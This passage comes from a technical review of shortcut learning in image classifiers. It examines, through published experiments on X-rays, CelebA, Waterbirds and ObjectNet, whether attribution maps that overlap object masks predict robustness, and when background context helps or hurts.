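The results on the crosses mostly support the belief that models generalise better when they attend to the object. Ordinary training gives an AUC of about 0. ActDiff and the adversarial method learn the task, while GradMask and RRR train less stably but still avoid overfitting to the box. Across all seeds, models with a higher IoU between map and crosses also have a higher AUC. The exception is Masked, which generalises even though its maps still highlight the box. It never saw the box in training, so it could not learn to use or ignore it.

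The X-rays give a different picture. These are the cardiomegaly results, with the IoU for each type of map:

| Training, cardiomegaly | AUC | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
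| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary, no planted correlation | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Masked has the highest AUC of the six methods trained with the correlation, but its input-gradient IoU is slightly below that of ordinary training. This comparison depends on the choice of map, because Masked's integrated-gradient IoU rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The AUC gain is also only about twice its standard error, because the Masked runs varied a lot between seeds.

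ActDiff is a more serious problem for the causal reading. It raised the IoU on all three maps to well above that of the model trained without the planted correlation. If the biased model scored lower because it lacked attention on the heart and lungs, ActDiff should have closed most of the AUC gap between 0.70 and 0.93. It raised the AUC by only 0.03, which is within the noise.

The pneumonia results separate the two measures more sharply:

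| Training, pneumonia | AUC | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, no planted correlation | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

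ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the integrated-gradient IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. One passage in the paper describes a minor increase in IoU, but the reported values fall on all three maps. Each map keeps as many pixels as the mask contains, so an IoU of 0.05 means the map covers roughly 10% of the mask, and 0.02 roughly 4%. This counts against the view that attention on the object is necessary for better generalisation, because a model can generalise much better than another without its map moving towards the relevant region.

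GradMask shows the reverse. It raised the input-gradient IoU from 0.10 to 0.17, matching the model trained without the planted correlation, but its AUC was 0.49, compared with 0.76 for that model. By that map, the same overlap accompanied both a fairly useful classifier and one no better than guessing, which is evidence that attention on the object isn't sufficient for good generalisation. It isn't evidence against a causal effect, because GradMask still raised the AUC substantially, from 0.20 to 0.49. This suggests that it removed much of the harm done by the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

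The same tables give some support to the belief. In both tasks, the ordinary model trained without the planted correlation has a higher AUC, and a higher IoU on every map, than the ordinary model trained with it. So the maps give some information about whether a model learned the shortcut, but much less about which repair worked. When Viviano and colleagues plotted IoU against AUC for every seed trained with the correlation, there was an upward trend in the synthetic task but not in either X-ray task.

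The pneumonia gains may not come from ActDiff's penalty. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for ActDiff's settings and allowed much weaker penalties. The best run multiplied the penalty by about $10^{-12}$ and still reached an AUC of 0.71. They suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the masks are small. The learning rate seems a more likely explanation, since it was 0.00004 in the main ActDiff runs and 0.00002 in this one, but 0.01 in ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues also chose settings and stopping points on validation data with the same reversed skew as the test data. A network trained slowly and stopped at the right moment may not yet have come to rely on the shortcut. When they gave the validation data the same skew as the training data, ActDiff's AUC on pneumonia was 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training.

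The pneumonia results are therefore weak evidence that ActDiff works, but they are still good evidence that attribution overlap can fail to track generalisation, because that conclusion does not depend on what made the better models better. The cardiomegaly gain from Masked training is more reliable, as it remained when the validation data changed (0.78 against 0.64). RRR was barely tested, because the search chose the smallest available penalty weight in both biased X-ray tasks.

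### Shortcuts with no location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". Their methods can't remove a misleading cue inside the mask, and filters that a network learns inside the mask may also respond to similar features outside it.

Suppose the scanner at one hospital makes every pixel 10% brighter, and a classifier uses only the average brightness inside the mask. Its gradient outside the mask is zero, so GradMask and RRR penalise nothing. Shuffling the background doesn't change the brightness inside the mask, so ActDiff penalises nothing either. Every attribution method consistent with these facts will place the whole map inside the mask. If brightness reliably identifies the hospital, the classifier still scores 0.90 in training and 0.10 on the reversed test set.

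This example doesn't refute the dependence argument, because the classifier is unaffected by the background. The example violates the argument's condition that objects look the same in both settings, which a move to another hospital doesn't guarantee.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used lightness to create a shortcut of this kind. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal images and brightening half of the vehicle images. The AUC was 0.97 on test images with the same pattern. It fell to 0.64 when darkening and brightening were equally common in both classes, whereas networks trained on such balanced images scored 0.89. The change affects the whole image, so there is no region that a model should have attended to instead.

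Texture can work in the same way. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid a texture over the whole of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and they varied the probability $p$ that an image carried the texture of its own class. They call this the precision of the cue. With ten classes, the information in bits that the texture carries about the label is

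$$I = \log_2 10 + p \log_2 p + (1 - p) \log_2 \frac{1 - p}{9}$$

They then trained linear readouts on seven frozen image representations and tested them on conflict images, in which the object and the texture belong to different classes. Averaged over the seven, the results were:

| Precision $p$ | Information in the texture | Accuracy with training correlation kept | Accuracy on conflict images | Conflict images labelled by texture |
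| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0 bits | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 bits | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 bits | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 bits | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Accuracy on conflict images has fallen by only 12 points at $p = 0.75$, although the texture already carries half of the possible information. It falls by another 33.5 points when the texture predicts the object perfectly. The readouts can still recognise many objects as long as some training images contradict the shortcut.

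Park and colleagues didn't measure any attention maps, but three of their seven representations come from frozen vision transformers. For these, the readouts that learned the object and those that learned the texture have the same CLS attention maps. Average accuracy was only 11.4% when the texture was a perfect guide, so the transformers could have kept little of their accuracy. The sufficiency reading therefore fails for CLS maps unless it also includes a condition on the readout.

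The textures are artificial and cover the background as well as the object, so this evidence doesn't show how often real photographs contain a shortcut that an object mask would miss.

### Localised and diffuse shortcuts

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes a rougher comparison on real data, between a shortcut that occupies particular places and one that seems to be spread out. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the shortcut was gender. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Each biased training set had 10,000 images, of which only 50 went against the correlation.

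Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the biased one, one trained for the same task on roughly balanced data, and one trained to predict gender or sex. It works in four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map (Grad-CAM by default) for every test image and network, and divide it into regions.
2. Rank the regions of each image by their average attribution, and take each region's median rank over all images.
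3. Remove from the ranks of the biased network and the gender network whatever the ranks of the balanced network can predict.
4. Correlate what remains. A high value means that the biased network draws on the same places as a gender classifier, beyond what the task explains.

For ResNet-50 on a 16×16 grid, the correlation was 0.96 on CelebA and 0.91 on CheXpert. The regions that contributed most were concentrated around the lower face on CelebA and scattered across the image on CheXpert.

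Achara and colleagues then used these regions to repair the biased networks without retraining. Just before the network averages its features over all positions, they reduced the weight of positions linked to the shortcut and increased that of positions linked to the task. As a control, they repeated this with the same weights moved to the wrong places. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Network and data | Unchanged | Reweighted | Weights in the wrong places |
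| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, CheXpert | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The CelebA result for ResNet-50 is some of the best evidence that location has a causal effect. The control uses the same weights but puts them in the wrong places, and it gains nothing on average. On CheXpert, the same procedure achieves little, as one would expect if the shortcut has no particular location. Achara and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation. Fluid around the lungs doesn't appear in the same place in every patient, so a single set of weights for all images might fail for that reason alone.

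CelebA also shows that a localised shortcut can lie on the object. Hair and chin belong to the same person, so an attention map that fell entirely on the person would not show whether the network used the hair or the chin. A mask of the hair would, but someone would have to know in advance that the hair matters.

### Looking for an unknown cue

People usually inspect maps because they don't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps help in this situation. They added one cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to a single class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class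 with the cue. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

They compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, and regarded scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak and scores above 0.75 as high. When the tag was in the image, the maps of spurious networks highlighted it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map, with all its weight on the tag, was 0.65 for plain gradients and 0.67 for integrated gradients. But the maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.56 and 0.46. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal networks (0.76) than for the spurious ones (0.71). The maps of spurious networks didn't reliably reveal the background blur, even to someone looking for it.

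A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) gave the model that relied on spurious cues a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been told about possible spurious cues. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been told about the possible cues and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on concepts named by the user.

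A map can also miss an unknown cue because the cue isn't in the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that was trained with an artificial patch as a shortcut and misclassified a test image. Grad-CAM couldn't show the patch because the test image didn't contain it, so the paper traces the error back to pixels in the training images, where the patch does appear. Similarly, if the classifier fails on the cow on the beach because there is no pasture, no map of that photograph can highlight the pasture.

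Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disagree with part of this, arguing that the similarity scores of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. They show that maps of pure noise score almost the same as ideal ones. They propose training a classifier to tell from a map whether the network relies on a shortcut. For each shortcut cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal ones on simple synthetic images, and held back 30 of each for testing. Using integrated-gradient maps, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one dataset and 99–100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was nearly as accurate on images that didn't contain the cue and came from unrelated classes, whose maps look normal to people.

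This is good evidence that maps contain information about shortcuts, even about noise spread over the whole image. It gives less support to the practice of inspecting maps by eye. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the cue in question, so the cue was unknown only to a human observer. The classifier also did not rely on overlap with the object, which is the property believed to improve generalisation.

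### Replies

Defenders of the belief can object that the X-ray experiments are unusual. The training sets are small (5,542 images for cardiomegaly and 2,696 for pneumonia), and few real shifts turn a 90% correlation into a 10% one. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for tests in other settings. On natural photographs, fine-tuning towards object masks did raise overlap and accuracy together, and Hong and colleagues also credit their gains on new photograph collections to maps that match the task-relevant regions. But an extreme shift should make a connection between overlap and accuracy easier to see, because models that rely on the shortcut lose much more accuracy. The small samples are a better objection because they make every comparison noisier.

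The masks are another weakness. The cardiomegaly circle contains nearly the whole chest, including any trace of the scanner there, so a high IoU doesn't mean that the network found the heart. If a mask covers a share $q$ of the image, a random map of the same size has an IoU of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.33 for a mask that covers half. With the pneumonia boxes, by contrast, the maps hardly locate the disease for any model. Even the model trained without the planted correlation reaches an IoU of only 0.10 with integrated gradients, so the fall from 0.05 to 0.02 is near the bottom of the scale.

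The strongest objection is that the maps may not show what the network uses. In a separate experiment, Clark and colleagues put a faint watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. Some networks were trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. Others were trained with it on half of each, and a third group never saw it in training. The shortcut networks clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the class. Yet five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance however the network had been trained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes explained 2–3%.

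The fall from 0.05 to 0.02 was found using integrated gradients, one of the five methods, so a null result of this kind can reflect a flaw in the map rather than in the hypothesis. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a clear case, in which a vision transformer was fine-tuned on images where every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. A separate network, trained to explain the original transformer, at first highlighted generic features of the class. After up to five rounds of adapting this network to the fine-tuned model, its map highlighted the circle instead.

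This reply doesn't explain all the X-ray results. ActDiff raised the integrated-gradient IoU on cardiomegaly from 0.33 to 0.58, so those maps did respond to what the network had learned. In both tasks, the results from occlusion, which changes the image and measures the response, also failed to track AUC. If maps are too unreliable to count against the belief, a map that falls on the cow isn't evidence that the classifier will recognise cows on beaches. Models that depend only on the object may still cope better with new backgrounds, but testing this requires some other measure of dependence.

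CLS attention maps are not obviously safer. None of these experiments tested them directly, and they have their own weakness because information leaks between patches. The X-ray results also don't settle how overlap and robustness are related among ordinary image classifiers. Researchers can study that with everyday photographs that come with object masks, such as those in RIVAL10.

Better controls would at least narrow the dispute. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) reports a training method that pulls attribution towards object masks, and checks the result with attribution methods not used in training. It also includes two control models that use the same masks only to alter the training images, not to penalise attribution maps. If such a control generalises as well as the main model, the benefit came from the information in the masks, not from correcting the map. The maps from the attribution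 methods not used in training also agreed better with the masks, but the paper cautions that this agreement doesn't prove that the model relies on the object.

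## The case for using context well

A third view is that context is evidence, which a good model weighs according to the situation, whereas the arguments so far treat the background as something a classifier should ignore. For example, people easily recognise an out-of-focus keyboard in an office, even though it may look like a white blob. If this view is right, a model does not need to confine its attention to the object to be robust, and doing so should not be the goal.

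### A blurred animal

Suppose a photograph shows either a cow or a horse, with equal prior odds. The animal is so blurred that its outline is only twice as likely for a cow as for a horse. It stands on a pasture, and in the training data a pasture is nine times as likely behind a cow. If the outline and the background are independent once the class is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

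$$\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{horse})} = 2 \times 9 = 18, \qquad P(\text{cow}) = \frac{18}{19} \approx 0.947$$

Without the background, the odds are 2:1, a probability of 0.667. If the model is used in a region where the correlation is reversed, so that a pasture is nine times as likely behind a horse, the correct odds are 2 × 1/9, a probability of 0.182.

| Probability of a cow | Context as in training | Context reversed |
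| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that uses the training ratio | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Model that ignores context | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Correct value | 0.947 | 0.182 |

Over many photographs with evidence of this strength, the outline favours the right animal two times in three. The background ratio is larger, so the model that uses context always chooses the animal that the background favours. It is right 90% of the time in the training region and 10% of the time in the reversed one, while the model that uses only the outline is right 67% of the time in both. Using context improves accuracy as long as the background favours the right animal more than two times in three.

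In a sharp photograph, by contrast, if the outline favours a cow by 99:1, a misleading background only reduces the odds to 11:1, and the model still answers "cow". If a model weighs context correctly, the background determines its answer only when the object is hard to identify.

A model might also relearn what the background means in a new place. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that this is possible without new labels if the stable cue and the changeable cue are independent given the class. In the example, 37% of the animals on pastures look more like horses in the training region, and 63% do in the reversed one. Since the outline is right two times in three, the model can calculate from the 63% that 90% are actually horses. This takes many unlabelled photographs from the new region. The cues may also not be independent, for instance if tall grass both marks a pasture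 and hides the animal's legs.

### How much context models use

Real backgrounds carry this kind of information. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled in the gaps. Placing the objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12–16 percentage points. Six models given only the filled-in backgrounds still classified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, with a thousand classes to choose from.

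Some of the 12–16 points may be due to the odd look of a cut-out object. A second experiment avoids this problem because every image in it is a composite. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. All 35 models were less accurate on the most dissimilar backgrounds than on the most similar ones, by about 9–19 points.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) found that context can both help and hurt the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. They asked the models to name the object in a marked region. In the original scenes, accuracy was about 0.8, and it fell to 0.5 when noise covered the object. When they had replaced the object with one of another kind, the same noise reduced accuracy from 0.4–0.5 to nearly zero. The models could apparently guess which object belonged in the scene, which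 helped only if that object was there. For objects that fitted the scene poorly, accuracy rose as they added noise to the surroundings.

They also examined attention in one model, which attended more to the target in its middle layers when it answered correctly. This is a correlation across images within a single model, so it doesn't show that models with more attention on the object generalise better. Models also differ in whether context helps. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised LLaVA's object recognition from 62% to 71%, whereas InternVL did better with the background.

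### Two tests of generalisation

Most robustness benchmarks test only one side of this. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested the same models on both:

- **Background-invariance.** The object is clear, but its pairing with a background is random, so context is irrelevant. (To a model trained on the usual pairings, such a background is often misleading rather than merely uninformative.)
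- **Object-disambiguation.** The object always appears on its usual background, but blur, fog, snow or another corruption makes it hard to recognise.

They pasted objects from ten classes onto ten plain colours (ColorObject) or ten kinds of scene (SceneObject), with one usual background per class. The training images came from two sources. The usual pairing held for 70% of images in one source and for 90% or 100% in the other. The network was a Wide ResNet, a small convolutional network.

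Besides ordinary training, they tried five methods that aim to make models robust to such correlations. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in both sources, VREx evens out the losses between them, and Fish aligns their gradients. MLDG rehearses a shift during training, and GroupDRO concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Ying and colleagues also introduced their own method, which adds two kinds of training image: objects on random backgrounds, and backgrounds with the object blacked out, for which the model must name the background. The loss is

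$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random background}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{background only}}$$

A high $\alpha$ trains the model to rely on the object, and a low $\alpha$ keeps information about the background in its features. The reported version uses $\alpha = 0.7$. Average accuracies over ten runs were:

| Training | ColorObject: background-invariance | ColorObject: object-disambiguation | SceneObject: background-invariance | SceneObject: object-disambiguation |
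| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 29.1% | 95.2% | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| IRM | 31.7% | 94.2% | 34.3% | 71.0% |
| VREx | 36.4% | 92.7% | 35.4% | 71.3% |
| GroupDRO | 40.9% | 90.6% | 34.2% | 68.2% |
| Fish | 41.1% | 92.7% | 36.9% | 71.3% |
| MLDG | 36.5% | 93.3% | 36.6% | 72.3% |
| New method | 43.0% | 92.0% | 36.8% | 73.9% |

On ColorObject, every method that improves on ordinary training in one test does worse in the other. Over 170 models per dataset, the correlation between accuracy on the two tests was −0.938 on ColorObject and −0.877 on SceneObject. Ying and colleagues conclude that models face a basic trade-off.

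The correlations probably overstate the trade-off. Of the 170 models, 110 come from the new method, trained with eleven values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This parameter directly controls how much the training favours the object over the background. Across the averages of the six established methods in the table, the correlation is about −0.89 on ColorObject but +0.66 on SceneObject, where IRM and GroupDRO do worse than ordinary training on both tests. Six averages are too few to establish either figure, but the trade-off on realistic scenes seems to come largely from varying $\alpha$.

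The new method beats ordinary training on both SceneObject tests, by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Ying and colleagues chose $\alpha$ partly based on its results on these tests, so gains this small may not carry over to new data.

### What the better models have in common

Ying and colleagues proposed that success in both settings needs two properties. The first is factorisation, meaning that the network represents the object and the background in separate directions of its feature space. Changing the object should then leave the background's part of the features alone. One of their three measures is

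$$\text{factorisation} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance from changing the object, within the background's directions}}{\text{total variance from changing the object}}$$

The other two measure how well a linear classifier can tell all twenty object and background classes apart, and how closely the distances between features match an ideal arrangement of those classes.

The second property is appropriate weighting. To measure it, they swapped the object and recorded how far the features or output moved, then did the same for the background and subtracted the second distance from the first. A high value means the model depends mainly on the object. This measures dependence more directly than an attention map does.

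They then tried to predict each model's average accuracy over the two settings. The figures are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the prediction explains on models held out from the fit:

| Predictors | ColorObject | SceneObject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 0.191 | 0.691 |
| The same, plus training method | 0.505 | 0.696 |
| The same, plus factorisation | 0.925 | 0.838 |
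| The same, plus weighting | 0.963 | 0.868 |

As weighting shifted towards the object, background-invariance improved and object-disambiguation got worse, so their average peaked at an intermediate weighting. This counts against maximising attention on the object if the model must cope with both settings. The position of the peak depends on counting the two tests equally. The regression may also partly recover $\alpha$, since $\alpha$ varied across most of the models.

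Ying and colleagues provide some causal evidence by intervening on ten ordinarily trained models per dataset. On SceneObject, they rotated the features so that the object's directions overlapped more with the background's. Background-invariance accuracy fell by 18.2%, but object-disambiguation accuracy rose by 6.0%, so the result doesn't support their claim that factorisation is necessary for both. Shrinking the background features and retraining the readout had tiny effects in the directions the theory predicts, raising background-invariance accuracy by 0.35 points and lowering object-disambiguation accuracy by 0.92.

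Ying and colleagues didn't measure attention maps, so their results are only indirect evidence about the necessity reading. The results suggest that a model that depends on the object alone would do poorly when the object is obscured, but they don't show that a model can rely heavily on context and still cope with random backgrounds.

### Masks that leave out too much

*The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (Parmar, Saab and colleagues, 2022) tested two training penalties, RRR and ActDiff, on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The models were trained on one collection and tested on four others that differed from it in hospital, patient age or both. When the masks covered only the abnormality, both methods had a lower average AUC than ordinary training.

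To find out what the masks were missing, they studied where an expert had looked while labelling the images, and then consulted a radiologist. Both pointed to the lungs, and the radiologist singled out their outer edges. Parmar and colleagues drew new masks of this region, and also tried simply enlarging the old ones. These are the average AUCs over the four new collections, from a training and validation set of 1,170 images and one of 8,540:

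| Training | 1,170 images | 8,540 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| ActDiff, abnormality only | 0.696 | 0.775 |
| ActDiff, enlarged masks | 0.717 | not reported |
| ActDiff, lung edges | 0.759 | 0.791 |

On the small set, the new masks raised ActDiff's AUC by 0.063, but only to about the level of ordinary training. With a larger mask, the penalty also restricts less of the image, so part of this rise may only reflect the penalty doing less harm. The larger set gives better evidence that the extra region helps, because the new masks beat ordinary training by 0.016 with ActDiff and 0.011 with RRR. The abnormality masks did no worse than ordinary training on that set, so narrow masks may do harm mainly when the sample is small.

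These results bear on the causal reading because they show that pushing a model towards the labelled object can reduce OOD accuracy. They are weaker evidence for the value of background context, such as the pasture behind a cow, because the edge of the lung is part of the collapsed organ and could reasonably be counted as part of the object.

### When removing a cue costs accuracy

Removing a misleading cue can lower accuracy even when the cue adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) show this with a linear model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The true answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the cue is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, where $\alpha$ is now a fixed number. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, as they say much of deep learning does.

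Without the cue, the model learns $\hat{y} = 2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight. With the cue, it can learn $\hat{y} = z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. This is exactly right if α is 2, but worse than ignoring $z_2$ if α is −2. The cue gives $z_2$ a weight that the training data never showed, and whether that weight helps depends on which examples turn up later. Removing the cue can therefore help one group and hurt another.

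Khani and Liang also trained a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version received an extra input that recorded whether the person wore earrings:

| Group | Share of data | With the earrings input | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
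| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the cue lowers average accuracy by one point and accuracy for people wearing both by almost eleven. Yet it raises worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, by 26 points, so by that measure it is a large success. Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. Without a separate input for hair colour, the network became more sensitive to changes in the earrings input.

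The earrings stayed visible in the photographs, so this experiment is only an analogy for masking a background. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between the two versions shrank as the training set grew.

### Where each approach pays

A model that never used context loses no accuracy when context is absent or misleading at deployment. Khani and Liang prove a version of this for their linear setting. If an adversary can set the cue to its worst value for each example, the model without the cue has the lower error. In the cow example, the model that ignores context has this protection, but it gives up 23 points of accuracy on blurred animals in the training region.

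*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) offers further support for ignoring context. Running models on the object's box instead of the whole ObjectNet scene improved accuracy by around 20–30%, and the boxes also did better under blur and noise, where context should help most. But the blur and noise affected the background too. Many ObjectNet scenes also contain several objects, so cropping removes competing objects as well as context, and it enlarges the target object.

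Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared crops, full images and a combination of the two. A detector proposes object boxes and scores how likely each is to contain an object. The system accepts the crop's label if the classifier's confidence in it, weighted by that score, beats the weighted confidence for the full image. With a small convolutional network, the accuracies were:

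| Test data | Full image | Object crop | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Spawrious (dogs on changed backgrounds) | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| FungiTastic (fungus species) | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

For the last two datasets, they also trained the crop classifier on crops. Magnification explains much of the ObjectNet gain, since cropping every image to its centre without looking for the object already gave 37.5%. Context can be expected to help identify the fungi because many species grow in particular surroundings, although the detector also located them less precisely. Full images also did better than object crops on MetaShift Animals. The combination is a good compromise on most of these datasets, but on Spawrious it scores 11 points below the crop alone.

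Ignoring context is safer when a model will be used in places that nobody can describe in advance, when the objects are usually clear, or when failure on a rare group would be serious. A wildlife classifier meant for new camera locations is one example. Context is worth using when the setting stays the same and the objects are often small, dark or partly hidden, as with a camera fixed at one site.

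Many deployments mix regions where the correlation between object and background holds with regions where it is reversed. In the blurred-animal example above, the model that uses context has higher average accuracy as long as fewer than about 29% of the photographs come from reversed regions. An operator who can collect unlabelled images from each new site could tolerate a larger share by estimating the local correlation before relying on the background.

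## Does attention on the object keep the background out?

According to the dependence argument, a classifier is guaranteed to score equally on a beach and on a pasture only if its output does not depend on the background. People who train models to attend to the object assume that an attention map on the object brings them close to such a classifier, but their critics doubt it. Experiments can test part of this disagreement, which is whether information from the background can reach the prediction even when the final attention map falls entirely on the object.

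### How water gets into the bird

When a 12-layer vision transformer processes a photograph of a bird on a lake, the vector at each bird patch initially depends only on that patch's pixels and position. The first self-attention step combines information from all positions, including those on the water, and a residual connection adds the result to the patch's vector. That vector can now contain some information about the water. Every other position is updated in the same way, so later layers mix vectors that are already mixtures. By the time the CLS token attends to the bird's patches in the last layer, their vectors may describe the whole scene.

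To put rough numbers on this, suppose there are only two positions, one on the bird and one on the water. In each layer, each position keeps 90% of its own content and takes 10% of the other's. After $n$ layers, the share of the bird position's content that came from the water is

$$\frac{1 - 0.8^n}{2}$$

which is 10% after one layer, 18% after two and 46% after eleven. If CLS then puts all its attention on the bird in the twelfth layer, the map has a mass of 1, although nearly half of what CLS reads started out at the water. In a real network, learned weights transform the content at every step and could filter out the water or amplify it. The 46% is therefore not an estimate for any actual model, but it shows why a last-layer map can't settle the matter.

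Background information can also reach CLS more directly. CLS attends to the other tokens in every layer, and the residual connection carries forward the information it gathers. If CLS attended to the water in the fifth layer, it may still hold that information in the twelfth, where the attention map shows only the bird.

Some attribution maps capture part of this mixing. For instance, the map that Chefer and colleagues penalised combines attention from all the layers. Most overlap scores use the last-layer CLS map, which includes only that layer's attention.

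### Masking before and after the network

Late masking forces the readout to use features only from positions on the object, which is what a perfect attention map would show. If the background still affects the prediction, information about it must have reached the readout through those features.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared this with early masking. Let $x$ be the image, $m$ the bird's mask, $m'$ the same mask at the resolution of the features, $h$ the backbone and $g$ the readout. The two designs are

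$$y_{\text{early}} = g\big(h(x \odot m)\big), \qquad y_{\text{late}} = g\big(h(x) \odot m'\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. Only with late masking does the backbone see the water.

They trained on 5,994 ordinary photographs from CUB, with the task of naming the species out of 200. They then tested on the Waterbirds images, which show the same species on pasted backgrounds. The score is plain accuracy over the 200 species, so it isn't comparable with the worst-group figures for telling waterbirds from landbirds. A segmentation network trained on CUB's outlines supplied the masks for both training and testing. In the frozen condition they trained only the readout, and in the fine-tuned condition they trained every layer. The accuracies on the new backgrounds were:

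| Network | Backbone | No masking | Late masking | Early masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | Frozen | 76.55% | 76.55% | 86.93% |
| ViT-B | Fine-tuned | 68.36% | 74.76% | 88.81% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Frozen | 65.96% | 77.95% | 80.10% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Fine-tuned | 76.20% | 78.42% | 87.01% |

With the frozen ViT-B, removing the background from the image raises accuracy by more than ten points, but discarding the background features does not raise it. We would expect this if the features at the bird's positions already contained information about the background. Fine-tuning without a mask lowers accuracy on the new backgrounds by eight points, while barely changing it on ordinary CUB images (89.20% before, 89.38% after).

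In the frozen ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, late masking by contrast achieves 85% of the gain from early masking. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, so information from the water moves towards the bird only a few positions at a time. After many layers a feature can in principle depend on most of the image, but nearby pixels usually have much more influence than distant ones. Self-attention can pass information between any two patches in a single step.

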